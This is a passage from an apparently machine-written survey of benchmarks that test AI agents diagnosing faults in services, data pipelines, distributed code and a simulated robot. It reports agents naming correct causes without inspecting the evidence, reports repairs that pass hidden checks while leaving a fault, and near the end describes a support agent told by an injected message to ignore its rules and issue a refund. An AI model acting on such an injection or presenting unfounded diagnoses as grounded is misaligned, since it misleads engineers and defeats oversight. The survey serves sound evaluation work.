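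Lu and colleagues describe a similar reconstruction in more detail. They start from the record of the injected fault, the telemetry from before and after the injection, and a graph of which service calls which. They link two components only if the fault could spread between them through a call or a shared resource, and unusual traces, metrics or log messages during the fault support the link.

Working backward from a symptom is much harder than working forward from a known fault. An error page could come from any of dozens of faults, and at each step back the investigator has to choose among several abnormal components. An experimenter working forward knows the starting point and also picks when the fault occurs, so its timing doesn't depend on customer complaints or busy periods, unlike the timing of deployments in the busy shop. That makes a before-and-after comparison much more trustworthy.

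In an invented example, an experimenter delays every reply from the shop's database by 400 milliseconds (ms), starting at 15:00. At 15:01 an alarm goes off because order pages are failing.

| Component | What it relies on | 14:50–15:00 | 15:00–15:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | – | Replies take 5 ms | Replies take 405 ms |
| Checkout service | Three database queries per order, one after another | Orders take 60 ms | Orders take 1,260 ms |
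| Recommendation service | Database, with saved copies of recent replies | Replies take 20 ms | Replies take 20 ms |
| Search service | Its own index | Processor load jumps from 30% to 85% at 14:56 | Load stays at 85% |
| Web server | The three services above; stops waiting for checkout after 1,000 ms | 0.2% of order pages fail | 98% fail |

1. Start at the database, where the delay is present as intended.
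2. List what relies on the database: the checkout and recommendation services.
3. Check each one. Orders take 1,200 ms longer, which is exactly three delays of 400 ms, so the link to checkout stands. The recommendation service hasn't changed, so that link goes, even though the service does call the database.
4. Continue from checkout to the web server. An order now takes longer than the web server will wait, which explains the failed pages.
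5. Stop, because the path has reached the alarm. It runs from the database through checkout to the web server.

An agent that started from the failing pages would suspect the search service. The web server relies on it and its anomaly came first, so it would be the favoured cause under the rule in Gopal and Krishnan's prompt. An agent that traced the fault forward from the injection would have no reason to consider the search service, because nothing connects it to the database and its load rose four minutes before the injection.

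However, the experimenter intervened only on the database, so the evidence for the later links still comes from observation and knowledge of the system. If the recommendation service had also slowed down, there would be two routes from the database to the failing pages, and the injection alone couldn't show which one mattered. To find out, the experimenter could keep the database slow, supply the web server with fixed recommendations and see whether the pages still failed. A rush of customers that began at 15:00 by coincidence could also be mistaken for an effect of the fault, but repeating the injection at other times would reveal the mistake.

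The files for *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, a related set of 635 cases from five test systems, also contain telemetry from before and after each injection, a record of the injected fault and a verified causal chain. In one case, an overloaded processor in the search service of a hotel booking site sets off alarms in that service and in the site's front end.

PAVE can label only faults that somebody injected. Agents still have to work backward from the symptoms to the cause, both in the test and in a real outage.

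### Right service, missing path

Fang and colleagues tested 11 leading models. On average, the models named exactly the right set of root-cause services in 20.7% of cases and at least one correct service in 76.0%. Agents often found one cause but missed others or added wrong ones. An agent can also do better on the looser measure by hedging. In the shop, blaming both the database and the search service would count as naming a correct service but fail the exact test.

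The third figure concerns the path. Agents connected a correct service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%, but the wording of the paper's abstract leaves it open whether that means 61.5% of all cases or of the cases with a correct service. The difference matters:

| If 61.5% is a share of | Correct service and verified path, share of all cases | Correct services without a verified path |
|---|---|---|
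| All cases | 61.5% | (76.0 − 61.5) / 76.0 ≈ 19% |
| Cases with a correct service | 0.760 × 0.615 ≈ 46.7% | 38.5% |

The first reading is more natural, but on either one, a sizeable minority of the apparently correct diagnoses are what Fang and colleagues call ungrounded. In the shop, an agent might correctly blame the database but wrongly claim that the fault spread through the recommendation service. An engineer who believed this account of how the order pages failed might waste an hour on a service that was working normally. The answer would still have passed the Waterloo team's test of paths, because the links exist in the call graph.

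*Cloud-OpsBench* reports a similar result from a different design. Its agents could name the right component and fault type without completing the chain of evidence for them. Its scoring accepts alternative sets of evidence, which seems fairer to an agent that reaches a sound conclusion by an unexpected route.

A correct path doesn't prove that the agent looked at the evidence either. In the study by Lu and colleagues, agents reported a path at the end of each run but didn't have to check its links with a query. An agent that knows the shop's call graph could guess the route through checkout without opening a trace. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, also scores whether the agent inspected the evidence its answer depends on.

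## DataTrace: correct diagnoses without supporting evidence

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that turns raw records into figures such as a company's daily revenue. It can finish without an error and still produce a wrong figure, so an investigator may have no failed request or alarm to start from. *DataTrace* tests whether agents can explain these wrong figures, as well as faults that do raise errors. It separately scores whether an agent named the right cause and whether it looked at the evidence for that cause.

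### The graph and the accepted path

DataTrace represents each pipeline as a dependency graph whose nodes are things an engineer could inspect: tables, columns, views (saved queries that other queries can read like tables), rules such as "no duplicate order numbers", tests, logs and users' problem reports. Links record relationships between nodes, such as one view reading from another or a problem report mentioning a table.

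Programs extract the links from the database's catalogue and from the text of its queries. To check the links between columns, the researchers altered one source column at a time, reran the queries and recorded which results changed. Every extracted link was real, but the programs missed about 6% of the real links, not counting columns that affect a result only by determining which rows belong together.

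For most tasks, the researchers inject a fault into a working pipeline. They might blank out some values, duplicate records, join two tables on the wrong column, or rename a column that later steps still look up under its old name. Then they rerun the pipeline and record what goes wrong. The accepted evidence path, taken from the graph, contains the faulty node and the nodes through which the fault reached the visible problem.

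The agent receives a description of the problem, a list of the tables and a list of fault types to choose from. It can sample rows, run queries, read logs and trace dependencies before it submits an answer. While OpenRCA 2.0 checks the path that an agent reports, DataTrace checks which nodes the agent's tool calls touched:

$$\text{evidence recall} = \frac{\text{nodes on the accepted path that the agent inspected}}{\text{all nodes on the accepted path}}$$

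A correct answer counts as supported if its recall is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is an unsupported correct diagnosis, which the researchers also call a lucky guess.

### A stale exchange rate

In the worked example in *DataTrace*, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. No test has failed. The fault is in the table of exchange rates, where a date is off by one and each day gets the previous day's rates. The error spreads like this:

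exchange rates → payments (converted to dollars) → revenue → dashboard figure

The accepted path consists of the first three nodes. Two agents both blame the exchange rates, which is correct:

- One opens the exchange rates and the payments and traces the dependencies, which also covers the revenue table. Its recall is 3/3, or 1.
- The other reads only the dashboard figure and the build log (the record of the pipeline's last run), then guesses. The paper gives its recall as 1/3. But neither of those two items is on the listed path, so by the definition its recall is 0/3, or 0.

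A recall of 1/3 would be right if the tools had counted one of the three tables as inspected for some other reason, but the example includes no such reason. The verdict is the same because both values are below 0.5.

The definition can also count an answer as supported when the agent never opened the table it blamed. For example, an agent that opened the payments and revenue tables but not the exchange rates would have a recall of 2/3, so its answer would count as supported even if it blamed the exchange rates.

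### Results for seven models

The main comparison uses 64 tasks from 13 pipelines, with two runs of each task per model. The prompt includes an explicit instruction to base the diagnosis on what the agent inspected.

| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported share of correct answers | Average evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% | 0.74 |
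| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 0.84 |

Across all seven models, 431 of 896 answers were correct, and 75 of those were unsupported. Accuracy varied a lot between models, but the share of correct answers that were unsupported stayed between 15% and 23%. These differences are too small to rank the models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 26%. All seven models were available by early July 2026, and newer models are probably more accurate. These results give no reason to expect that better accuracy alone would lower the unsupported share.

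Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected 84% of the accepted path on average but was wrong four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected less of the path and was right more than three times as often. So agents often open the right tables and still blame the wrong one. Blanked-out values are an extreme case. In a pooled analysis of runs with this fault, models named the right type of fault 93% of the time but the right node only 6% of the time.

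Coding agents also sometimes reach a correct program through a weak process. In *AgentLens* (2026), this happened in 10.7% of the runs that passed their tests on 47 programming tasks. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, a much wider spread than in DataTrace, though the two benchmarks define a lucky success differently.

### Error messages that name the cause

All 75 unsupported correct answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as a build error or a failed test:

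| Symptom | Runs | Correct | Correct but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 602 | 326 | 75 |
| Silent fault | 294 | 105 | 0 |

The stale exchange rate in the paper's example is a silent fault, and guesses about silent faults never succeeded in the main comparison.

The obvious explanation is that agents infer the cause from the symptom alone. If somebody renames a column, the next build stops with an error that contains the missing column's name. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 diagnosed every renamed column correctly, but 92% of its runs on this fault lacked supporting evidence. A revenue figure that is $3 million too low contains no such clue, so an agent has to follow the dependencies to find the cause.

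The comparison is observational, and the silent faults differ from the explicit ones in more than their symptoms. They also come from only 21 of the 64 tasks. But *DataTrace* also reports two small experiments on the clue itself:

- The researchers hid the build and test logs from GPT-5 but kept the precise description of the symptom. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 43% to 42%.
- With GPT-5 mini, they hid the logs and also replaced the description with a general category of problem. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to none, and accuracy fell from 35% to 10%.

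Together, these results suggest that the description of the symptom mattered more than the logs. The second experiment had only 20 runs in each condition, and the number of correct answers fell from seven to two. Three of the five lost answers were unsupported. The other two were supported, so agents that did investigate may also have used the description to decide where to look.

An error message that names a missing column is real evidence of the cause, but DataTrace gives no credit for it because it counts only nodes on the path. Suppose a view of daily orders fails because it can't find a column called "customer_id". Somebody may have renamed the column in the upstream table or mistyped the name while editing the view. The error message fits both explanations, and checking the upstream table would show which is right. An agent can skip that check fairly safely in the benchmark because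 the prompt states that somebody planted a fault and lists a renamed column among the options, whereas an agent at work has no such list.

### Distance and unread sources

Accuracy falls as the fault gets further from the symptom. In the main comparison it drops towards zero at five links, though few tasks are that deep. The decline is clearer in an earlier trial with older models. GPT-5 was right in 88% of cases when the fault was one link away and 67% when it was three links away, while GPT-4o mini fell from 38% to 6%. When GPT-4o mini was wrong, it had usually stopped about one link too early and blamed a node between the symptom and the true cause.

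Agents also rarely open some sources, such as query plans. A query plan is the database's description of how it will carry out a query. It can show, for example, that a query pairs every row of one table with every row of another. No model opened a query plan in more than 12% of its runs. *DataTrace* suggests that models may have seen few query plans in training, but does not test this. Skipping the plan isn't always a mistake. When *DataTrace* injected this row-pairing fault, agents opened a plan in about 4% of runs and located the fault from a failing test instead.

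Users' problem reports are a better example of evidence that agents should have read. In one run, GPT-5 identified the right type of fault but blamed the wrong table. It never opened a user's report that the link to the account table was empty. On one pipeline, GPT-5 mini read no reports under the normal prompt. When the researchers changed the prompt to point out the reports and require tracing upstream before answering, it read reports in every run, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. Reading the reports may account for only part of the gain, because the new prompt also required upstream tracing.

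### Training agents to inspect the evidence

The researchers also trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to produce fewer unsupported answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model attempted each task 12 times, and each attempt received a score:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \times (w_c + w_g \times \text{evidence recall}) - w_d \times \mathbf{1}[\text{blamed a planted false lead}]$$

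The weights w set how much each part counts. Evidence adds to the score only when the answer is right, so an attempt can't gain points just by opening files at random. Training then compares each attempt's score with the average of the 12.

In a hypothetical example, w_c and w_g are both 1 and false leads are ignored. A correct answer with full evidence scores 2, a correct guess with no evidence scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. If six attempts trace the fault and six guess it correctly, the average score is 1.5, so training encourages tracing and discourages guessing. If two attempts trace the fault, four guess it correctly and six are wrong, the average is about 0.67. Correct guesses are then above average, so training encourages them too, though less than tracing.

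The researchers compared this with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce prepared examples of good investigations. They ran the two experiments on different sets of test tasks, so each result should be compared with its own baseline.

| Training | Correct | Unsupported share of correct answers | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first set, about 500 runs) | 29.2% | 16.3% | 24.4% |
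| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 5.4% | 34.7% |
| None (second set, about 180 runs) | 22.8% | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| Imitation | 34.1% | 39.3% | 20.7% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 27.5% | 42.9% | 15.7% |

The last column for the second set is supported accuracy, the share of correct answers minus the share of correct but unsupported ones. Imitation raised accuracy by 11 points but barely raised supported accuracy. Imitation with a different selection of examples did somewhat better, with an unsupported share of 29.5%. *DataTrace* also reports an imitation result for the first set, but it can't be right, because correct but unsupported answers (20.0%) outnumber correct answers (17.1%).

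The researchers offer two reasons why imitation failed. The first is that short, successful examples taught the model to answer decisively and avoid false leads, but not to gather evidence on new tasks. This is consistent with the model almost ceasing to blame false leads. The second is that supported and unsupported answers carry the same label, so imitation doesn't distinguish between them. This reason is less convincing, because every prepared example showed the evidence being inspected, so the model had no guesses to copy.

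The researchers used preference training to discourage the model from guessing. They gave it pairs of runs that reached the same correct answer, and trained it to prefer the run that followed the evidence over the one that guessed. This didn't help. They suspect that the model learned to prefer longer runs with more tool calls, and that the examples covered too few types of fault.

DataTrace argues that reinforcement learning works because the model sees its own guesses and investigations of the same task receive different scores. If so, training should fail for a model that never investigates. Qwen2.5-14B is such a model, at least for renamed columns, where almost none of its correct answers had support. The same training only reduced its unsupported share from 27.6% to 26.3%.

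Another control, in which the researchers repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only, weakens the case for rewarding evidence. On renamed columns, the unsupported share still fell from 62.2% to 29.2%, compared with 20.8% for the version that rewarded evidence. So about four fifths of the improvement came without a reward for evidence. This may be because tracing a fault leads to the right answer more often than guessing does, so a reward for correctness already favours tracing.

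The gains carried over to two pipelines the model had not trained on. The unsupported share for renamed columns fell from 72% to 38% on one and from 77% to 61% on the other. The effect nearly vanished with a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which went through a related procedure that kept selecting tasks on which it tended to guess. On the same test as the seven models above, it gave 75 correct answers before the procedure and 77 after, and ten were unsupported each time.

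Other projects also include evidence in the reward. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), which trains a model to diagnose patients, follows the same principle as DataTrace. It gives no reward for looking at test results alone, and in cases with medical images, it gives only a basic reward for a correct diagnosis if the model never obtained a specialist's report. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to search the web, instead gives partial credit for finding intermediate facts, up to a fixed limit, even if the final answer is wrong. With the same starting model and questions, the agent trained this way did better on four of five benchmarks than one rewarded only for correct answers, and worse on the fifth. Partial credit helps a model learn from near misses, but it may also reward collecting facts that the model then fails to use.

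### The cutoff and other valid routes

The choice of 0.5 as the cutoff strongly affects the measured size of the problem. When recalculated for 20,026 runs from across the project, the unsupported share was 31% with a cutoff of 0.3, 41% with 0.5 and 70% with 0.6. The ranking of fault types by how often they led to guessing was fairly stable, so comparisons between fault types are more reliable than any single percentage.

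An agent can also reach a sound diagnosis by a route that the scoring doesn't count. To see how often this could happen, the researchers rebuilt all 64 tasks and looked for the shortest routes from a symptom to the fault. In seven tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route to the fault and still have a recall below 0.5. Three of these tasks have several equally short routes. The other four have only one shortest route, but the accepted path combines evidence from several symptoms, and an agent may need only one symptom to find the cause.

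This is a count of tasks where the scoring could be unfair, so it doesn't measure how many of the 75 unsupported answers deserved credit. Experts could judge that by reading the runs. The researchers have designed such a review but have so far tried it only with simulated raters.

### Whether the evidence informed the answer

Evidence recall can also overstate how much an agent relied on the evidence, because the agent may open a table, ignore its contents and give an answer it had already settled on. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore adds a third score. Besides checking whether the answer is right and whether the agent saw the required evidence, it checks whether that evidence supports the answer's main claims.

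Even a perfect score on all three would not show whether the evidence determined the agent's answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no record of a single run can establish this. Suppose two agents take the same steps on the same data and give the same answer, but only one would have changed its answer if the data had been different. A judge who sees only their records cannot tell them apart. These records are themselves logs, so a judge who concludes from one that the agent gave its answer because of a particular table is also inferring a cause from a log.

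Zhang and Li therefore took 18 biology questions about gene activity in single cells and made versions of the data that removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer. In one run, they had deleted the gene that identifies a certain cell type. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as the only option left. Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers met all three conditions of being correct with the original data, responding when the evidence was removed, and following the evidence when it was reversed.

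Much of the gap probably comes from prior knowledge. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with codes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% on ten of the questions. Models know much less about an invented company's exchange rates than about human genes, so the gap may be smaller for pipelines. But table names and error messages can suggest an answer before an agent opens anything.

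*DataTrace* includes a small intervention of this kind on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Whenever the agent opened a node on the accepted path, the researchers replaced the node's contents with a notice that access was restricted, but evidence recall still counted the node as inspected. Of the 17 diagnoses that had been correct and supported in the normal run, the agent changed 2. In the other 15, it named the same cause without seeing the contents that supposedly supported it. It may have found the same information elsewhere, since a pipeline often holds several copies of the same data, or it may never have needed the contents. The 2 changes are also hard to interpret, because the researchers didn't rerun the tasks without the restriction to see how often the answer changes by chance.

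## Searching code and choosing probes: DistDebug-Bench and RoboDx

DataTrace compares what an agent inspected with a path that the researchers had worked out in advance. In real work, an agent has no such path and has to keep deciding what to examine next. Two benchmarks from November 2026 test how well agents make these decisions. In DistDebug-Bench, the agent can read all of a large system's source code, and the difficulty is finding the few lines that matter. In RoboDx, the agent can't see the code of a faulty robot program, and each measurement it takes of the program counts against it.

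### Finding a few lines in a large system

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines at once. The agent gets the incident report, any attached logs, and the source code from before the fix. It must return the blocks of code that caused the failure, with an explanation.

Three people labeled each bug by independently studying the report and the developers' fix, marking the smallest block of old code that contained the fault, and settling their differences. This produced 219 blocks with a median length of four lines. Nearly half of the bugs have more than one block, and about two thirds of the reports never name the faulty function. In early trials, some agents found the fix in the repository's history, so the team removed it.

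Coverage is the share of labelled files or blocks that an answer includes. Precision is the share of the blocks in the answer that match a label. Each model made three attempts at every bug:

| Model | Files covered | Blocks covered | Block precision | Blocks per answer | Bugs with unstable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 3.3 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 19 |
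| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 3.6 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 1.4 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 1.8 | 33 |

GPT-6 Astra usually found the right file but missed more than a quarter of the causal blocks, and over half of the blocks it named were wrong. Naming more blocks raises coverage but lowers precision, so scoring on coverage alone rewards a model for listing extra blocks in case they are causal.

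GPT-6 Astra covered far more of the blocks when the bug report named a faulty function (94.8%) than when it named no relevant code (65.6%). Neither group had a usable stack trace, the list of functions running at the moment of a crash. This comparison is observational, and bugs may simply be easier when somebody can already name the faulty function.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same distributed-system bugs with and without extra logs, traces and notes about the code. With this material, the share of bugs that the models fixed rose from 31.0% to 50.0%. This shows that better starting evidence helps, although another agent had prepared the material, so part of the search was already done.

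### From the election to the shutdown code

ZooKeeper is a program that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. One server leads, the others follow, and a majority must agree on each change. A bug report from Apache ZooKeeper, number 2845, describes how one server can end up with a record that the others lack:

1. Server C leads, and A and B follow. All three hold the same data, called T0. C receives a request to create a record and writes this change, T1, to its disk.
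2. A and B restart before C can send them T1.
3. A and B form a new majority, with B as leader.
4. C joins them and gives T0 as its latest state. B has T0 too, so it sends C nothing.
5. C restarts and replays the changes on its disk, including T1. It now has a record that A and B have never seen.

Everything in this failure seems to involve elections and synchronization. ZooKeeper keeps that code in a directory called "quorum", and several agents searched there first. Some kept searching there and blamed the synchronization code, which is a coherent explanation because B did fail to notice T1.

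C reported T0 even though its own disk contained T1, because it kept its old in-memory database through the election and that copy did not include T1. The labelled code is four lines in the server's shutdown routine, outside the quorum directory, that leave the in-memory database in place. The developers had introduced this behaviour on purpose. In Apache ZooKeeper's *ZOOKEEPER 2678*, a user with a 3.4 GB database complained that servers cleared and reloaded everything before each election, and that recovery could take well over five minutes. Under the old behaviour, C would presumably have found T1 while reloading, and B could have dealt with it.

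Two runs of GPT-5.3-Codex show how close the two explanations were. Both began by searching for the retained database. One then followed the synchronization code and missed the shutdown routine. The other also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened that routine and found the cause.

The example is less clear-cut than Jiang and colleagues suggest. The report's title already names the retained database as the cause, so the agents mainly had to find the code responsible. The published label also lists a second block, inside the quorum directory, so an agent that never left that directory could still have found half of the answer.

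A change to the synchronization code might also have prevented the inconsistency, which would make that code a cause too on Woodward's account. But the benchmark gives credit only for the code that the annotators judged to contain the original fault. This convention is sensible, but it could lower the scores of good diagnoses.

To see how often this happens, the team audited 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that had covered no labelled block. Nine had the wrong hypothesis, five were superficial or incomplete, and two lacked the decisive link. The other four explained the whole failure correctly but placed the fault in a different part of the code. In a larger check, two AI reviewers examined 178 missed blocks. They agreed that about 4.5% deserved credit, and one of them alone would have credited 16.3%, so most of the misses are real by either count.

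The team also tested whether better diagnoses lead to better repairs. They chose six bugs for which they had both a good and a bad diagnosis, and gave a repair agent the good one, the bad one or neither, keeping everything else the same. Out of 18 attempts per condition, the agent edited a labelled block in 9 with the good diagnosis, 2 with no diagnosis and 0 with the bad one.

This shows that the repair agent used the diagnosis, but it's weak evidence that the bugs got fixed. The outcome measured was where the agent made its edit, and an agent that has just read a function's name is likely to edit that function. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be due to chance.

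### Tunnel vision

Jiang and colleagues call it tunnel vision when an agent settles early on a plausible local explanation and rarely abandons it, which resembles the anchoring that the Waterloo team labelled. As a rough measure, Jiang's team examined 124 runs and found that in 98 of them the final answer included at least one of the first two source files the agent had opened. Only 9 of the 80 successful runs had answers made up entirely of files opened later.

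The first files clearly matter, but these counts don't show that staying with them causes agents to fail. Of the 98 runs that ended where they began, 71 succeeded (72%), compared with 9 of the 26 that ended elsewhere (35%). Moving on probably didn't cause the failures either, since agents may be more likely to move on when a bug is hard. A better measure would be how many of the runs that began in the wrong place recovered, but the published counts don't separate those runs. Most of the 124 runs also used an agent program that the main comparison paired only with two older models, GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

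Individual runs provide more direct evidence. Yan and colleagues found that even accurate information, such as the output of a failing test, could make a strong model fixate on the wrong layer of a system when the observation was far from the fault. In another ZooKeeper bug, the decisive clue was an exception in one server's log. The agent searched that log for "Exception" in successful runs, but in failed runs it searched for terms about elections or read particular lines, and found only irrelevant errors. Claude's search for a single error name at Anthropic went wrong in much the same way.

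Small differences like these can lead the same model to different diagnoses. GPT-6 Astra's block coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points between its three attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs. But variation explains only a small part of its shortfall, because always picking the best of the three attempts would raise coverage only from 72.6% to 76.5%. Most of the missing blocks were missing every time, so an engineer who gets the same answer from three runs of an agent shouldn't take that as corroboration.

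### Buying measurements of a robot

*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) studies a simulated two-wheeled robot that must drive along a route. Its software contains one or two injected faults. To diagnose the faults, the agent gets the documentation and the result of one drive, but not the code. It also gets a catalogue of hypotheses and a budget of 12 units for probes, which are measurements of the faulty robot. A status report uses 1 unit, a drive under a special condition uses 2, and a test-bench drive uses 3.

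In the main example, the catalogue has 12 entries: four single software faults, four pairs of those faults, three hardware faults, and "no fault". The true cause is a pair of software faults. One makes the robot steer back toward its route with a tenth of the correct strength. The other removes a cap on the speed command, so the robot no longer slows down while turning. The missing cap is harmless on its own because a robot that steers properly turns quickly.

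Claude Opus 5.5 chose a drive along a long straight. The robot's top speed was 0.6 m/s, exactly the rated limit, and Opus concluded that a missing speed cap was unlikely. But a later line of code limits the final speed anyway, so the result would have been the same with or without the cap. Opus then named the weak steering as the only cause.

### Which probe to buy first

A probe can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Suppose the shop's errors have three equally likely explanations: a connection leak, a slow database disk, or both. The prices and predictions below are invented.

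| Probe | Price | Leak alone | Slow disk alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load an order page | 1 | Error | Error | Error |
| Count connections idle for five minutes | 1 | Many | None | Many |
| Time a read from the database's disk | 1 | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Send the same traffic to a copy of the shop | 3 | First error after 7 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 4 minutes |

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) measures what a test has taught somebody as log₂(hypotheses left before ÷ hypotheses left after), in bits. If the count finds no idle connections, only the slow disk is left, and the gain is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it finds many, two hypotheses are left and the gain is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Before anyone runs the probe, the expected gain is:

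$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.58 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.58 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

Timing the disk also has an expected gain of 0.92 bits. Loading the page gains nothing, because every hypothesis predicts an error. Sending traffic to a copy always identifies the right hypothesis, gaining 1.58 bits, but only 0.53 bits per unit of price. The best first probe is therefore either of the two cheap ones that gain 0.92 bits.

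Suppose the agent counts connections first. Two times in three it finds many idle ones and has to time the disk as well, so it uses 1.67 units on average instead of 3. If it stopped after finding the idle connections, it would blame the leak alone and be wrong half the time, because evidence for one fault doesn't rule out a second.

The calculation takes the predictions as given. It is easy to guess that a leak leaves connections open, but predicting that the first error would come after 7 minutes with a leak and after 4 minutes with both faults requires a very good model of the shop.

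### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

RoboDx compares agents with two reference procedures. One buys the probe with the highest expected gain per unit of price, as in the shop, and the other buys probes at random. Both have the simulator's exact prediction for every hypothesis and probe, and discard any hypothesis whose prediction differs from what the robot did.

Dan also tried other combinations of who chooses the probes and who draws the conclusion. Each entry counts correct answers:

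| Choice of probes | Conclusion | One fault (44 tasks) | Two faults (50 tasks) | All 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected gain | Exact comparison with the simulator | 44 | 50 | 94 |
| Random | Exact comparison with the simulator | 22 | 47 | 69 |
| Opus | Exact comparison with the simulator | – | – | 88 |
| Opus | Opus | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| Highest expected gain | Opus | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Highest expected gain | Opus, with the simulator's predictions | 44 | 50 | 94 |

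Opus generally chose probes that gave it good enough evidence. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, exact comparison would have identified the true cause from the probes Opus had already run. Giving it every probe result raised its score only from 42 to 51. Opus also beat random probing on single faults, where the choice of probes matters more.

In the main example, the robot finished the first drive in 22 seconds, while the simulator predicts 20 seconds for weak steering alone. Only the true pair matches the first drive, so a procedure with exact predictions needs no probes. The random procedure's result of 47 out of 50 therefore doesn't show that probes can be chosen carelessly.

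Opus lacked accurate predictions of what each hypothesis would produce. When it could get these from the simulator, it solved all 94 tasks while still choosing its own probes. When Dan had it write down its own predictions instead, it solved 40, compared with 38 without them, and only 15% of its predictions were close to the simulator's in every respect. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the general situation in which the evidence is present but the comparison needed to judge it doesn't exist yet.

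The prompt didn't mention that a cause could consist of two faults, although the catalogue listed pairs. In 16 of the 50 double-fault tasks, Opus named just one of the two faults, which the scoring counts as wrong even if the other fault is harmless alone. The gap between Opus and the reference procedures is also far smaller on single faults. Given the same observations but not the simulator's predictions, Opus solved 35 of the 44 single-fault tasks and 3 of the 50 double-fault tasks. With the predictions, it solved every task. A preference for simple answers could therefore explain much of the result. Adding a sentence about double faults to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

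The reference procedures also had information that reasoning could not replace. If they ignored exact numbers and used only facts such as whether the robot finished its drive, they could identify the true pair in only 4 of the 50 double-fault tasks. The documentation may not contain enough detail to work out the numbers. Opus's score of 10 out of 50 is therefore better evidence that an agent diagnosing a system like this needs a simulator or a test copy than that Opus reasoned badly.

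*Causal Discovery Bench* traced nearly all mistakes to the choice of experiments, whereas most mistakes in RoboDx came after that choice. The tasks differ a lot. RoboDx supplies a short list of causes and a menu of probes, which makes gathering evidence easier, but it then requires precise predictions about a moving robot.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) studied agents that had help with inference. The agents planned chemistry experiments to identify one of 20 reaction mechanisms, and after each experiment a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than two standard methods for choosing experiments. Weaker agents often recognized the plausible mechanisms but were worse at predicting how results would differ between them. A method with access to a simulator did better than all the agents.

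A language model could also suggest experiments or questions and let a program pick the one with the highest expected gain, as in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026). On a shopping task, this system asked more informative questions than a language model alone. But the program's choice depends on the accuracy of the predictions it uses, and the RoboDx results suggest that these predictions are the weak point in an unfamiliar physical system.

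RoboDx has a separate repair test in which agents can see and edit the code. The robot passed every hidden check after 49 of Opus's 50 double-fault repairs, but only 17 of those 49 had removed both faults. Most of the remaining faults were settings whose correct value the documentation didn't state, so Opus may have had no way to detect them. In the main example, it restored the steering but left the speed cap missing. The robot's return to normal showed that the weak steering had made a difference, but couldn't rule out other faults.

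## Explaining failed agent runs by replaying them

A failed agent run leaves a log of every message, tool call and result. To explain the failure, a person or another model usually reads the log and names the decisive step, which researchers commonly define as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Naming that step is therefore a claim about the effect of an intervention, which someone who only reads the log has to guess.

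*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before, though a reader might blame it because that's where the money left.

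### Reading the transcript

Much of the later work tests such readings on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 labelled failures in multi-agent systems. People designed the systems behind 58 of the failures, and an algorithm generated the systems behind the rest. In the original tests, the best methods named the labelled step in 8.8% of failures from the human-designed systems and 25.5% of those from the algorithm-generated ones. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reached 29.3% and 52.0%. It has a language model turn each transcript into a graph of subtasks, agents and data flows, then search backward through the graph, without rerunning the agents.

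*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares scores like these with simple rules that pick a step without using the log. Always picking the last step is correct for 12% of the first group, which beats the original 8.8%. Always picking the first step is correct for 16% of the second group, well below 52%.

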